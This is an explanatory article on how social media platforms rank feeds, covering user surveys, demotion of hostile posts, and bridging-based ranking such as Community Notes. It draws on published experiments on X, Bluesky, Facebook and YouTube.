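An invented example shows how large the weight has to be. A platform has two posts to rank, one quarrelsome and one helpful, and it gives likes a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 15. It has also asked a sample of users whether posts like these were worth their time.

| | Quarrelsome post | Helpful post |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted like | 0.05 | 0.10 |
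| Predicted comment | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Score from engagement | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Predicted "worth my time" | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Score with a survey weight of 1 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Score with a survey weight of 1.75 | 1.475 | 1.475 |
| Score with a survey weight of 2 | 1.55 | 1.65 |

The helpful post starts 0.70 behind and gains 0.40 for each point of survey weight, so it moves ahead once the weight exceeds 1.75 (0.70 / 0.40). At any lower weight, the platform could truthfully say that it ranks by what people find worthwhile without changing the order of these two posts. YouTube has not published its weights, and the Mozilla Foundation has doubted that the company puts satisfaction ahead of engagement.

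The weight also has to make up for poor predictions. One platform at the workshop said that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real ones. Predictions from such a weak model will stay close to the average. If it predicted 0.45 and 0.55 for the two posts instead of 0.30 and 0.70, the helpful post would need a survey weight of more than 7.

Facebook's 2021 rule for political posts would have ranked the helpful post first without any survey. With no weight on comments, the helpful post scores 0.10 and the other scores 0.05. But the rule would also lower the score of a helpful post with thank-you comments from fifty people, whereas a survey could distinguish the two kinds of comment thread.

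Some companies adjust only the posts for which they have confident predictions and leave most of the ranking unchanged. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a ranking at Meta that adds a fixed bonus to a post if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, and subtracts a penalty if it is below 0.38. The penalty grows as the prediction falls. They set these thresholds so that about 80% of the bonuses and 60% of the penalties would go to the right posts. Under such a scheme, the quarrelsome post in the table would receive a small penalty, and the helpful post would receive no bonus because its prediction of 0.70 is below the threshold.

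### What happened when platforms tried it

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. Several said that at least one such survey was associated with better long-term retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and his co-authors knew of no clear public evidence for this. Companies have since published more evidence.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers of Facebook's short-video feed rated how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests identified a match, they were right about 48% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers was right 63% of the time, and it found 66% of the videos that people said matched their interests, up from 45%. Meta now uses the model's predictions to boost some videos modestly and demote others.

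Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain that the answers are so few compared with clicks that they would barely change an ordinary model. They therefore gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which clicks cannot overwrite, and had the main model learn from the preferences stored there. The table compares the published results.

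| Source | What users judged | Survey answers | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Match with their interests | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2%, rule violations −0.34% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Likelihood of returning for similar posts | Not given | Sessions per user +0.03%, reported content −1.4%, "not interested" −2.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Satisfaction with the video | Satisfied +0.5% to +0.9%, dissatisfied −0.7% to −1.1% | Watch time about +0.5% |
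| Yu and colleagues | Whether the video was inappropriate | Inappropriate −2.1% | Reports −1.8%, dislikes −2.6% |

The better survey answers are the least surprising of these results, because each company trained its model to produce them. The drops in reports and "not interested" taps are more persuasive, because people give that feedback unprompted. These drops suggest that using surveys in ranking helps to avoid posts that annoy people.

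The results are less encouraging on compulsive use. Engagement rose in three of the four cases, which makes the change easy for a company to accept, but means that people who want to watch less are now watching slightly more. Asking viewers about single videos can't reveal this problem, because someone may honestly give each of thirty cooking clips five stars and still regret spending the evening on them.

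Bakhshi and colleagues' wording makes this difficulty worse. They asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that forecasts who will use the service the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time, or matched their interests, gave no significant improvement. But someone who opens the app every night against their better judgement should, if they are honest, answer "very likely". The question asks them to predict their behaviour, whereas the older question about worthwhile time at least lets them object to it.

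Their result also seems to conflict with Meta's announcement, which credits the interest question with better retention. Both could be true, since someone's answer about one video may not help much in predicting whether they return tomorrow, while a feed full of better matches may gradually give millions of people more reason to come back. But Meta doesn't say how much retention improved, and the 0.03% in the other study is about three extra sessions in every ten thousand, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect.

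Effects on people's lives are even harder to find. The workshop's participants agreed that changes to ranking can alter how often people report specific experiences, such as bullying, but seldom alter how satisfied they are with the platform. Well-being and polarisation typically change by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. These averages could still hide large effects on a few vulnerable people.

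A company can also use surveys to judge a new ranking without putting the answers into the formula. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that Pinterest asks users about qualities such as inspiration and relevance when it evaluates new models before launch. This works even with a few thousand answers, because the company needs only an average for each version of the feed, not a prediction for every person and post.

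### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Companies can't ask often, because surveys interrupt people, and most people ignore them. Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those people answer, so it gets answers for fewer than one view in ten thousand.

The people who answer also differ from those who don't. Suppose TikTok asks 10,000 people about a crude video, half of them regular users and half occasional ones. Of the regular users, 4% (200 people) answer, and 40 of them dislike the video. Of the occasional users, 1% (50 people) answer, and 30 of them dislike it. In total, 70 of the 250 people who answered, or 28%, dislike the video. But if those who answered are typical of their groups, 20% of the regular users and 60% of the occasional ones dislike it, which makes 40% overall.

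Yu and colleagues correct for this by training a second model to predict how likely each user is to answer, then dividing each answer by that probability. A regular user's answer counts 25 times and an occasional user's 100 times, which gives the correct 40%. The correction fails if the occasional users who answer are unlike those who don't, for example because only the most offended answer.

The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou shows it only after a person has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that the answer reflects some experience of it. This excludes everyone who swiped away in disgust after two seconds. Bakhshi and her co-authors included videos that people had skipped, so some of the answers came from people who had barely watched.

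Small changes in wording can produce quite different answers. People at the workshop had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes someone angry and whether it would make other people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once dealt with this by making most of the options positive: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

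A company that tries many wordings of a survey question can also choose the one that gives the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to find a useful question, but when the company then demotes a post because users dislike it, it is presenting its own earlier decision as the users' decision.

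Users' survey answers don't always favour accurate posts. In Cunningham's experience, people often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time. But in a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% when the company ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question. For news, YouTube's quality ratings can overrule its predictions of users' satisfaction, because somebody may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

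### How creators respond, and what it costs

Creators adapt to whatever a platform rewards. In 2019 a Facebook analyst found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running many of the most popular American pages for Christians, African Americans and other groups, mainly by reposting material that had already done well. Surveys should be harder to exploit, because the company chooses respondents at random, so a creator can't send supporters to fill them in.

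However, creators could still game the model that predicts the survey answers. Meta's model uses predicted likes, shares and similar actions as inputs because real survey answers are scarce. If widely shared posts have tended to get good ratings, a creator who tricks people into sharing a post may also raise its predicted rating, at least until enough viewers of such posts have answered a survey and the company has retrained the model.

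A better target can also cost money at first, as YouTube found when it lost a fifth of its views. Individual employees may have more to lose than the company. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that promotions and bonuses often depend on engagement, and that most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than three months. In Facebook's experiment with quality scores, the benefit took up to two years to appear. An engineer who proposed such a change would have to ask her managers to accept lower engagement now for a gain that would probably appear only after her tests had ended.

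Cunningham distinguishes poor-quality posts, such as misleading headlines, from what he calls sensitive ones, including nudity, abuse and extreme partisanship. Showing fewer poor-quality posts often raises retention in the long run, but showing fewer sensitive posts often lowers it. YouTube says that borderline videos cost it revenue because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them, so it may still benefit from showing fewer of them even if it loses viewers. Platforms limit sensitive posts partly from conscience and partly under pressure from advertisers, app stores and regulators. Cunningham estimates that they often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderation, although sensitive posts typically affect retention by 0.1% or less.

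## Showing hostile posts and extreme accounts less

If Cunningham is right that abuse and extreme partisanship help retention slightly, a platform that wants a calmer feed may have to accept slightly lower retention. Platforms usually demote hostile posts, which means placing them lower in the feed so that fewer people see them, without removing them. Many of these posts break neither the law nor the platform's rules, so a company may have no grounds for deleting them but still not want to promote them.

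### How demotion works

Engineers first have to define what they want less of, precisely enough that two people would agree on most examples. "Harmful" is too vague, while "expresses dislike of people who support the other party" is closer. They then ask people to label a few thousand posts and use the labels to train a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a new post is to have the unwanted quality. Or they can give the definition to a large language model and ask it whether each post fits.

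The simplest way to use the result is to subtract a penalty:

new score = old score − λ × h(x)

Here h(x) is the estimated probability that item x is hostile, and λ is the size of the penalty, which the platform sets. In the earlier example, the jibe at a politician scored 0.273 and the friend's holiday photo 0.098. If the classifier gives the jibe a 0.80 probability of being hostile and the photo 0.02, the photo ranks above the jibe once λ exceeds about 0.22 (0.175 / 0.78).

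A hostile post that provokes enough replies can still rank highly despite a fixed penalty. To prevent this, engineers can multiply each post's score by 1 − h(x), where h(x) is the post's estimated hostility from 0 to 1. A post with a hostility of 0.8 then keeps only a fifth of its score, no matter how many replies it gets. But this backfires when the score is already negative, because multiplying −0.20 by a fifth raises it to −0.04. Engineers can also leave the scores alone and move each hostile post down by some number of places.

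Finally, platforms have to check for errors, because a classifier can raise surprisingly many false alarms when the unwanted quality is rare. About 6% of posts on Bluesky, a network similar to X, are toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 posts, it demotes 54 of the 60 toxic ones and 47 of the 940 harmless ones, so nearly half of the posts it demotes are harmless. A stricter threshold would spare more harmless posts but miss more toxic ones. Wrongly demoting a post is easier to tolerate than wrongly deleting it, which is a good reason to use demotion for doubtful cases.

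### How much position matters

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, each with ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read more about. Different people saw the same posts in different positions. The odds that someone would pick a post were about 40% lower when it was in sixth to tenth place than at the top. A post with a 25% chance of being picked at the top would have about a 17% chance in those lower positions.

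Only 27 of the participants said a post's position had influenced their choices. Position also made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made participants thought a post was. Demoting a post therefore seems to reduce the attention it gets without making readers think less of it, and readers are unlikely to notice the demotion.

The experiment probably understates the effect of a large demotion, because participants could see all ten posts and had two minutes to choose. In a real feed, most people will never scroll to a post in 300th place.

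### Ten days on X with fewer hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether demoting hostile posts changes how people feel. They re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and reordered it before they saw it, so the researchers didn't need X's help. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science* in November 2025.

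A small model first picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5, a language model, then checked each one for eight markers: dislike of the other party's supporters, unwillingness to have contact with them, distrust of people in general, opposition to cooperation between the parties, a biased view of politically charged facts, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, and support for partisan violence. A post with at least four counted as hostile. About a third of the political posts, or roughly a tenth of everything in the feed, met this standard.

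The extension multiplied each hostile post's original position by its number of markers and by ten, then moved the post down that many places. A post in first place with four markers dropped 40 places, and one in tenth place with six markers dropped 600. The median participant saw 94 posts a day, so they might still see the first post but almost certainly not the second. Participants with the re-ranked feed saw 91% fewer hostile posts than a control group.

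In a parallel experiment, the researchers added hostile posts instead, raising exposure by 23%. They took these from the highest-scoring posts that X had recently shown to other participants with the same politics. In both experiments, the feeds stayed the same for the first three days, and the new ranking ran for the next seven. The table shows the effects compared with each control group, on scales from 0 to 100.

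| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Calm and excitement did not change. The final survey showed no significant differences in how often people had felt various emotions on social media over the past week, so the effects on anger and sadness were probably brief. About three quarters of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience.

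A two-point shift would move someone from 30 to 32 in warmth towards the other party. Piccardi and his co-authors point out that Americans' feelings took about three years to cool by that much. This comparison makes the effect sound large, partly because the cooling has been slow. The true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 4.1 points. Nobody measured whether the change lasted beyond the follow-up survey. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects might fade or build up over time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a six-month experiment, included a feed that demoted toxic posts. Across its alternative rankings, affective polarisation improved by an average of only 0.03 standard deviations.

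Removing nine tenths of the hostile posts from view warmed people's feelings by about as much as adding a quarter more cooled them. If all hostile posts had the same effect, the removal should have done much more. The added posts were among the most extreme, so perhaps a few very hostile posts cause most of the harm. In that case a platform could get much of the benefit by demoting far fewer posts. But the margins of error are wide enough that the effect per post might not differ between the two experiments.

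The evidence on whether demoting hostile posts reduced engagement on X is mixed. In the 2024 version of the study, the changes in visits, time, likes and reposts were all too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw fewer hostile posts spent 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in their control group, but people who saw more hostile posts also spent less time there than their controls. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, participants who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

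Participants liked political posts more often than other posts, but among political posts, they liked 4.6% of the hostile ones and 5.2% of the rest. This suggests that X could replace some hostile political posts with calmer ones without necessarily losing likes, though it might lose angry replies.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

A platform can also demote accounts instead of judging posts one by one. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts, of which 95 post once a day and five post 40 times a day. Those five accounts write 200 of the 295 posts in her chronological feed, or 68%. If the platform shows her at most five posts a day from any account, their share falls to 21%, and the platform doesn't need to analyze the content of any post. The drawback is that the cap also limits useful accounts that post often, such as a weather service during a storm.

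William Brady and his colleagues tried a version of this in the eight-week Bluesky experiment mentioned earlier. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds around the 2024 American election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed them chronologically, and the third, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and very frequent posters.

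Descriptions of the third feed differ on whether it selected posts by their content. In Kellogg Insight's account, Brady says that it involved no "top-down decision about content". But according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the feed also lowered the probability of showing toxic posts and raised that of constructive ones. If so, some of the fall in toxicity came from selecting against toxic posts, and the experiment can't show how much a platform would achieve by limiting loud accounts alone.

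The researchers counted posts that were about political groups, made moral judgements or expressed emotion. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that the engagement feed contained 5% more such posts than the chronological feed before the election, and 23% more after it. Moral outrage was up by as much as 79%. The new feed had 6% to 7% fewer of these posts than the engagement feed, a modest cut that would still have left it with about 15% more than the chronological feed after the election.

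The effects on people were patchy:

| Outcome | Engagement feed, compared with chronological | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| How much people thought others in their network disliked the other party | Up about 4.5 points after the election | No significant change |
| Accuracy about what others find acceptable | Down about 5 points | Better |
| Enjoyment of Bluesky after the election | Lower | Higher than with the engagement feed |
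| People's own engagement with toxic or emotional posts | No significant change | No significant change |

The researchers also detected no change in how extreme people's views on political issues were. They could rule out large effects on behaviour but not small ones. Averages may not be very informative, because only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of such engagement.

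The improvement in accuracy may not make people more polite. People with the engagement feed saw more toxic posts, but they underestimated how acceptable others found them. Brady attributes this to the angry objections that toxic posts often attract, which lead readers to conclude that the community disapproves. A reader with a more accurate view would have learned that other people mind toxic posts less than she thought.

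People liked Bluesky as a whole better with the new feed than with the engagement feed, even though they rated the new feed's posts slightly less enjoyable. A company that tested the new feed only by asking about individual posts might have rejected it. The result may not apply to larger platforms, however, because Bluesky's users lean left and people who chose a smaller network may be unusually glad to avoid the larger networks' feeds.

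### What hiding toxic posts does to time and revenue

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that showing people less toxic content can cost a platform money. The researchers recruited 742 people to install an extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension recorded what everyone saw for two weeks, then hid toxic posts, comments and replies from half of them for six weeks. A classifier estimated the fraction of human raters who would call a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone want to leave the discussion. The extension hid any text for which that estimate was above 0.3.

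This removed 7% of the text items on the screen and cut their average toxicity by 73%. Time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The researchers estimate that, at ordinary advertising prices, the two companies lost about $440 in total over the experiment. That is a small amount for a few hundred users, but a similar percentage of Facebook's whole revenue would be a very large sum.

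The same people used some of the time they saved to spend 1.8 minutes more per day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension didn't hide anything. A platform that acts alone may therefore send some of its users to a less careful competitor.

The people whose feeds were less toxic also wrote less toxic posts and comments, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Brady's team found no such change, perhaps because they reduced the toxicity of feeds much less. If reading toxic posts makes people write more of them, changing everyone's feed would do more good than this experiment could show.

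People may have used Facebook less simply because there was less of it to see, or because the extension interfered with a feed that Facebook had tuned for them. The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment in which 4,120 people saw posts with varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned no money by doing so, apparently because they wanted to see the argument.

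Reading a hateful post seems to leave people worse off. There were signs that they wanted more money to read further posts like it than to read further posts like a similar neutral one. There was no such difference for a post that merely contained swearing, and people found it more entertaining than the clean version. A single toxicity score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of post. A platform that demoted hatred but not swearing might annoy its users less, and perhaps keep more of their time, than one that demoted both.

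### YouTube's borderline videos

The best-known demotion policy began in January 2019, when YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos. These came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting a fake cure for a serious illness. The company identified them much as it rates quality, using human judges and trained models. It left the videos on the site, where people could still search for them, and could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

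By the end of that year, YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. The figure shows that demotion can greatly reduce viewing that comes from recommendations. But it excludes viewing that came from searches, subscriptions or links on other sites, so it doesn't measure how much total viewing fell.

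YouTube has since relaxed some of its rules on removing videos. In 2023 it stopped deleting false claims that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 American presidential election. In 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that creators banned under old rules on Covid-19 and elections would have a chance to return. Both decisions make YouTube's handling of borderline recommendations more important, though neither was about recommendations, because when a company stops deleting a kind of video, its recommender determines how many people see it.

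### Is demotion hidden censorship?

Critics call secret demotion "shadowbanning". They argue that it lets a company silence people without telling them, and that it leaves them no removal to appeal, because the post is still up. Supporters of demotion reply that every ranking demotes something, because moving one post up moves others down. X already lowers the ranking of posts by strangers and repeated posts by one author, and hardly anyone calls this censorship.

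Nobody has a right to the top of a feed, and ranking by engagement is a choice too. But an ordinary ranking is based on predictions of what each reader wants, so the same post can rank high for one reader and low for another. A penalty for hostility pushes the post down for everyone, including people who follow its author because they want to read such things. When the penalty depends on political content, the company is also judging which arguments people should hear.

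Keeping a demoted post available does not settle concerns about censorship. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team had removed nothing because "there might be censorship concerns". But their participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts, so for the writers of those posts, demotion would have differed little from deletion.

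The definition of hostility matters even more. Piccardi's instructions to the language model listed challenging the legitimacy of election results as an undemocratic practice. That makes sense when an election was fair, but after a stolen election the same rule would lead the model to label protesters' posts undemocratic. The marker for bias was even broader. It could include posts that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most political argument.

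Requiring four markers was supposed to prevent one loose definition from deciding the result. But four of the markers tended to appear together: dislike of opponents, unwillingness to have contact with them, general distrust and biased views of facts. A post could therefore count as hostile without supporting violence or anything undemocratic. The classifier flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats', which could reflect a real difference in what they saw or a bias in the model.

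In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that posts expressing dislike of opponents, opposition to cooperation or biased views of facts were associated with colder feelings by the end of the study. Such posts seem to matter for polarisation, but some are very hard to tell apart from ordinary, angry politics. A platform could more easily defend demoting only calls for violence and other extreme posts, but that could miss these less extreme ones.

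Classifiers can also mistake dialect for offensive language. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used sets of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Much of the error came from the human labels, and people were less likely to label such a tweet offensive when they were told about the dialect. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to compare false alarms between groups using labels from people who know the dialect, because more labels of the original kind would contain the same mistake.

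These problems are a reason to limit demotion more than to abandon it, because ranking by engagement also favours some voices, with even less thought given to which ones. A platform could demote posts only for readers who don't follow the account, much as YouTube exempted subscribers. An angry columnist's followers would still see her columns, but she would find it harder to reach strangers. The platform could also publish its error rates and its definition of what it demotes, and tell authors when it has demoted them, as the Digital Services Act already requires in some cases.

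## Promoting posts that opposing sides both value

A company could promote posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other, instead of trying to define hostility. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking. It doesn't require a list of bad opinions, but somebody still has to decide which disagreements count.

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) say the aim is to increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides" without stopping people from arguing or moving everyone to the political centre. They don't recommend simply showing people more posts from the other side, since some research suggests that this can make relations worse. For example, a Republican who sees more posts by furious Democrats probably won't think better of Democrats.

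### Counting groups instead of people

The signal Ovadya and Thorburn find most promising is "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who would normally disagree. Suppose a small network has 100 users, of whom 80 lean one way politically and 20 lean the other. The table shows what share of each group approves of each of three items, and three ways to turn those rates into a ranking.

| Item | Majority (80 people) | Minority (20 people) | Average approval | Group rates multiplied | Lower of the two rates |
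|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 | 10% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 60% |
| Z | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.38 | 40% |

Average approval ranks X above Y because the majority, which loves X, is four times as large as the minority. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates ranks Y far above X, at 0.36 against 0.09, because a low rate in either group lowers the product, however large the other group is.

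The ranking still depends on the formula. Multiplication puts Z just ahead of Y, since strong approval in one group can make up for weak approval in the other. A stricter rule ranks each item by its approval in the group that likes it least, which puts Y first. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this max-min agreement.

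A platform can choose the groups in advance, for example by political party, or use software to find them from people's reactions. Polis, an open-source tool that has informed digital policy in Taiwan, asks people to vote on each other's comments and sorts them into two to five groups by how they voted. Groups found this way may not have differences that need reconciling. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of librarians and people who like fishing.

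A pattern of approval looks the same in any language, which gives reactions a practical advantage over the classifiers that platforms use to find hostile posts. But a feed ranked purely by diverse approval could fill up with videos nearly everyone likes, such as those of puppies, without any benefit to politics.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, which selects notes to show on posts rather than ranking the posts themselves. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to a post, other volunteers rate the notes, and the platform shows the public only those that score well enough. At first, 84% of a note's raters had to find it helpful, so a large or well-organised camp could get its own notes shown. Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022.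 Meta has since adopted a similar system.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the method, which predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A real rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The terms are:

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
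- iᵤ is the rater's leniency, since some people approve of nearly everything.
- iₙ is the note's quality, meaning whatever approval the other terms leave unexplained.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways.

The computer adjusts all these numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings. People who tend to rate notes alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers, without anyone labeling them as left or right.

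An invented example shows why the quality term rewards agreement between opposing sides. Suppose the mean and the rater's leniency add up to 0.5, and every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. All the +1 raters find a note helpful, and all the −1 raters find it unhelpful. A note viewpoint of 0.5 reproduces these ratings exactly, giving 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 (helpful) for the +1 raters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 (unhelpful) for the −1 raters. Since viewpoint fully explains the ratings, the note's quality is zero, even if 80 of its 100 raters found it helpful.

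Now suppose both sides find a note helpful. The viewpoint term can't explain that, because it lowers the predicted rating for one side by as much as it raises it for the other. Only a quality of 0.5 gives a predicted rating of 1 for everybody. Twitter published notes with a quality of at least 0.40, so it would have published this note but not the partisan one.

That leaves notes that only one side has rated. If ten +1 raters find a note helpful and nobody else has rated it, either a quality of 0.5 or a viewpoint of 0.5 would fit their ratings. The engineers therefore added a penalty for large values that is five times as heavy for quality as for viewpoint. With the other terms held fixed, the combination that fits with the smallest penalty is a viewpoint of about 0.42 and a quality of about 0.08, so the note stays hidden until people on the other side also find it helpful.

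Recommenders have long used the same kind of formula to predict what each person will like. An ordinary recommender would use the whole sum, so it would show partisan notes to people who agree with them. Community Notes discards the part that varies by person and gives each note one score for everybody.

The procedure also filters out some raters, a step that later caused trouble. After a first round of scoring, the computer drops anyone whose early ratings matched the results less than 66% of the time, as well as anyone who has written too many poorly rated notes. It then repeats the calculation with the remaining raters. In the 2022 data, these filters removed about half of all raters.

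### Better notes, but few of them

Wojcik and his co-authors, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of the site's users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the figure was 22%. But the company used this survey to choose between several candidate algorithms, so the winner's result probably overstates its effect. In a new survey of almost 16,000 people the following April, the reduction was 26%.

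The clearer gain was in appeal across parties. Democrats found the new notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. Twitter then showed notes to a random selection of users during normal use, and those users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts with notes.

Most notes never reach the public, though. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), raters reached a consensus on only 11.5% of notes. Some of the rest had too few ratings, and others failed because the two sides disagreed. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on how the system works in different languages, raises the concern that bridging favours topics people can agree on and may neglect plainly false but contentious claims. For example, a correct note may stay hidden if one party's supporters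 don't want to hear that a rumour is untrue.

Waiting for agreement also delays notes. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, cite research which found that notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, whereas half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that some notes disappear after being displayed, and that displaying a note can make later ratings more polarised, as people who dislike it vote it down.

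### Agreement or conformity?

A ranking rule can also change how its users behave. Bertani and her co-authors compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch to bridging. Contributors became less divided into two camps, even among those active in both periods. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, but the negative ratings followed party lines less closely.

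The researchers suggest that people gave more negative ratings because newcomers must build a good record as raters before they can write notes, and finding flaws in notes is an easy way to do that. This can't explain much of the increase, because Twitter introduced the requirement only in September 2022, the last month of their data. The evidence that notes improved is also weak. Ten outside judges scored a sample of 160 notes and rated the later ones higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

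*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from the period after September 2022, when contributors began to gain standing if their ratings matched a note's eventual status and lose it if they didn't. Over the following months, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial topics, where a false post may do the most harm, also received relatively fewer notes.

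Both studies found contributors moving closer together. Bertani's team regards this as a fall in polarisation, while Alimohammadi's sees people hiding their real opinions to protect their standing. Ratings alone can't show which is right, because someone who has changed her mind and someone who has learned to guess the result will give the same rating. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and the pool of contributors was changing throughout. But the second explanation is especially serious for a bridging system, because if minority raters copy the majority, their approval no longer shows that a note appeals to both sides.

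Alimohammadi and her co-authors propose judging raters by their consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the note and the rater's leniency and viewpoint, then measures how erratically that person's actual ratings depart from the predictions. A rater who regularly disagrees with the result keeps her influence as long as her ratings follow a steady pattern, while someone who clicks at random loses it. In tests on data the researchers had held back, the method predicted ratings better than X's own.

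### Five alternative feeds for six months

Community Notes relies on volunteers to rate how helpful notes are. A feed has to rank millions of posts that hardly anyone has rated, so designers have mostly turned to models that predict which posts opposing sides would both value. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues report the largest test of such feeds. They held a contest for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the winners and added two of their own.

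The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and so covered the American presidential election. Each person had one of five new feeds or, in the control group, the platforms' usual ranking. The new feeds worked as follows:

- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if classifiers found reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, shared interests or personal stories in them.
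- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, partly with posts that defied expectations about the parties, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model thought both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable.
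- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the person's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A negative number is good in the first column and bad in the second, and an asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Feed | Affective polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
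| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* |

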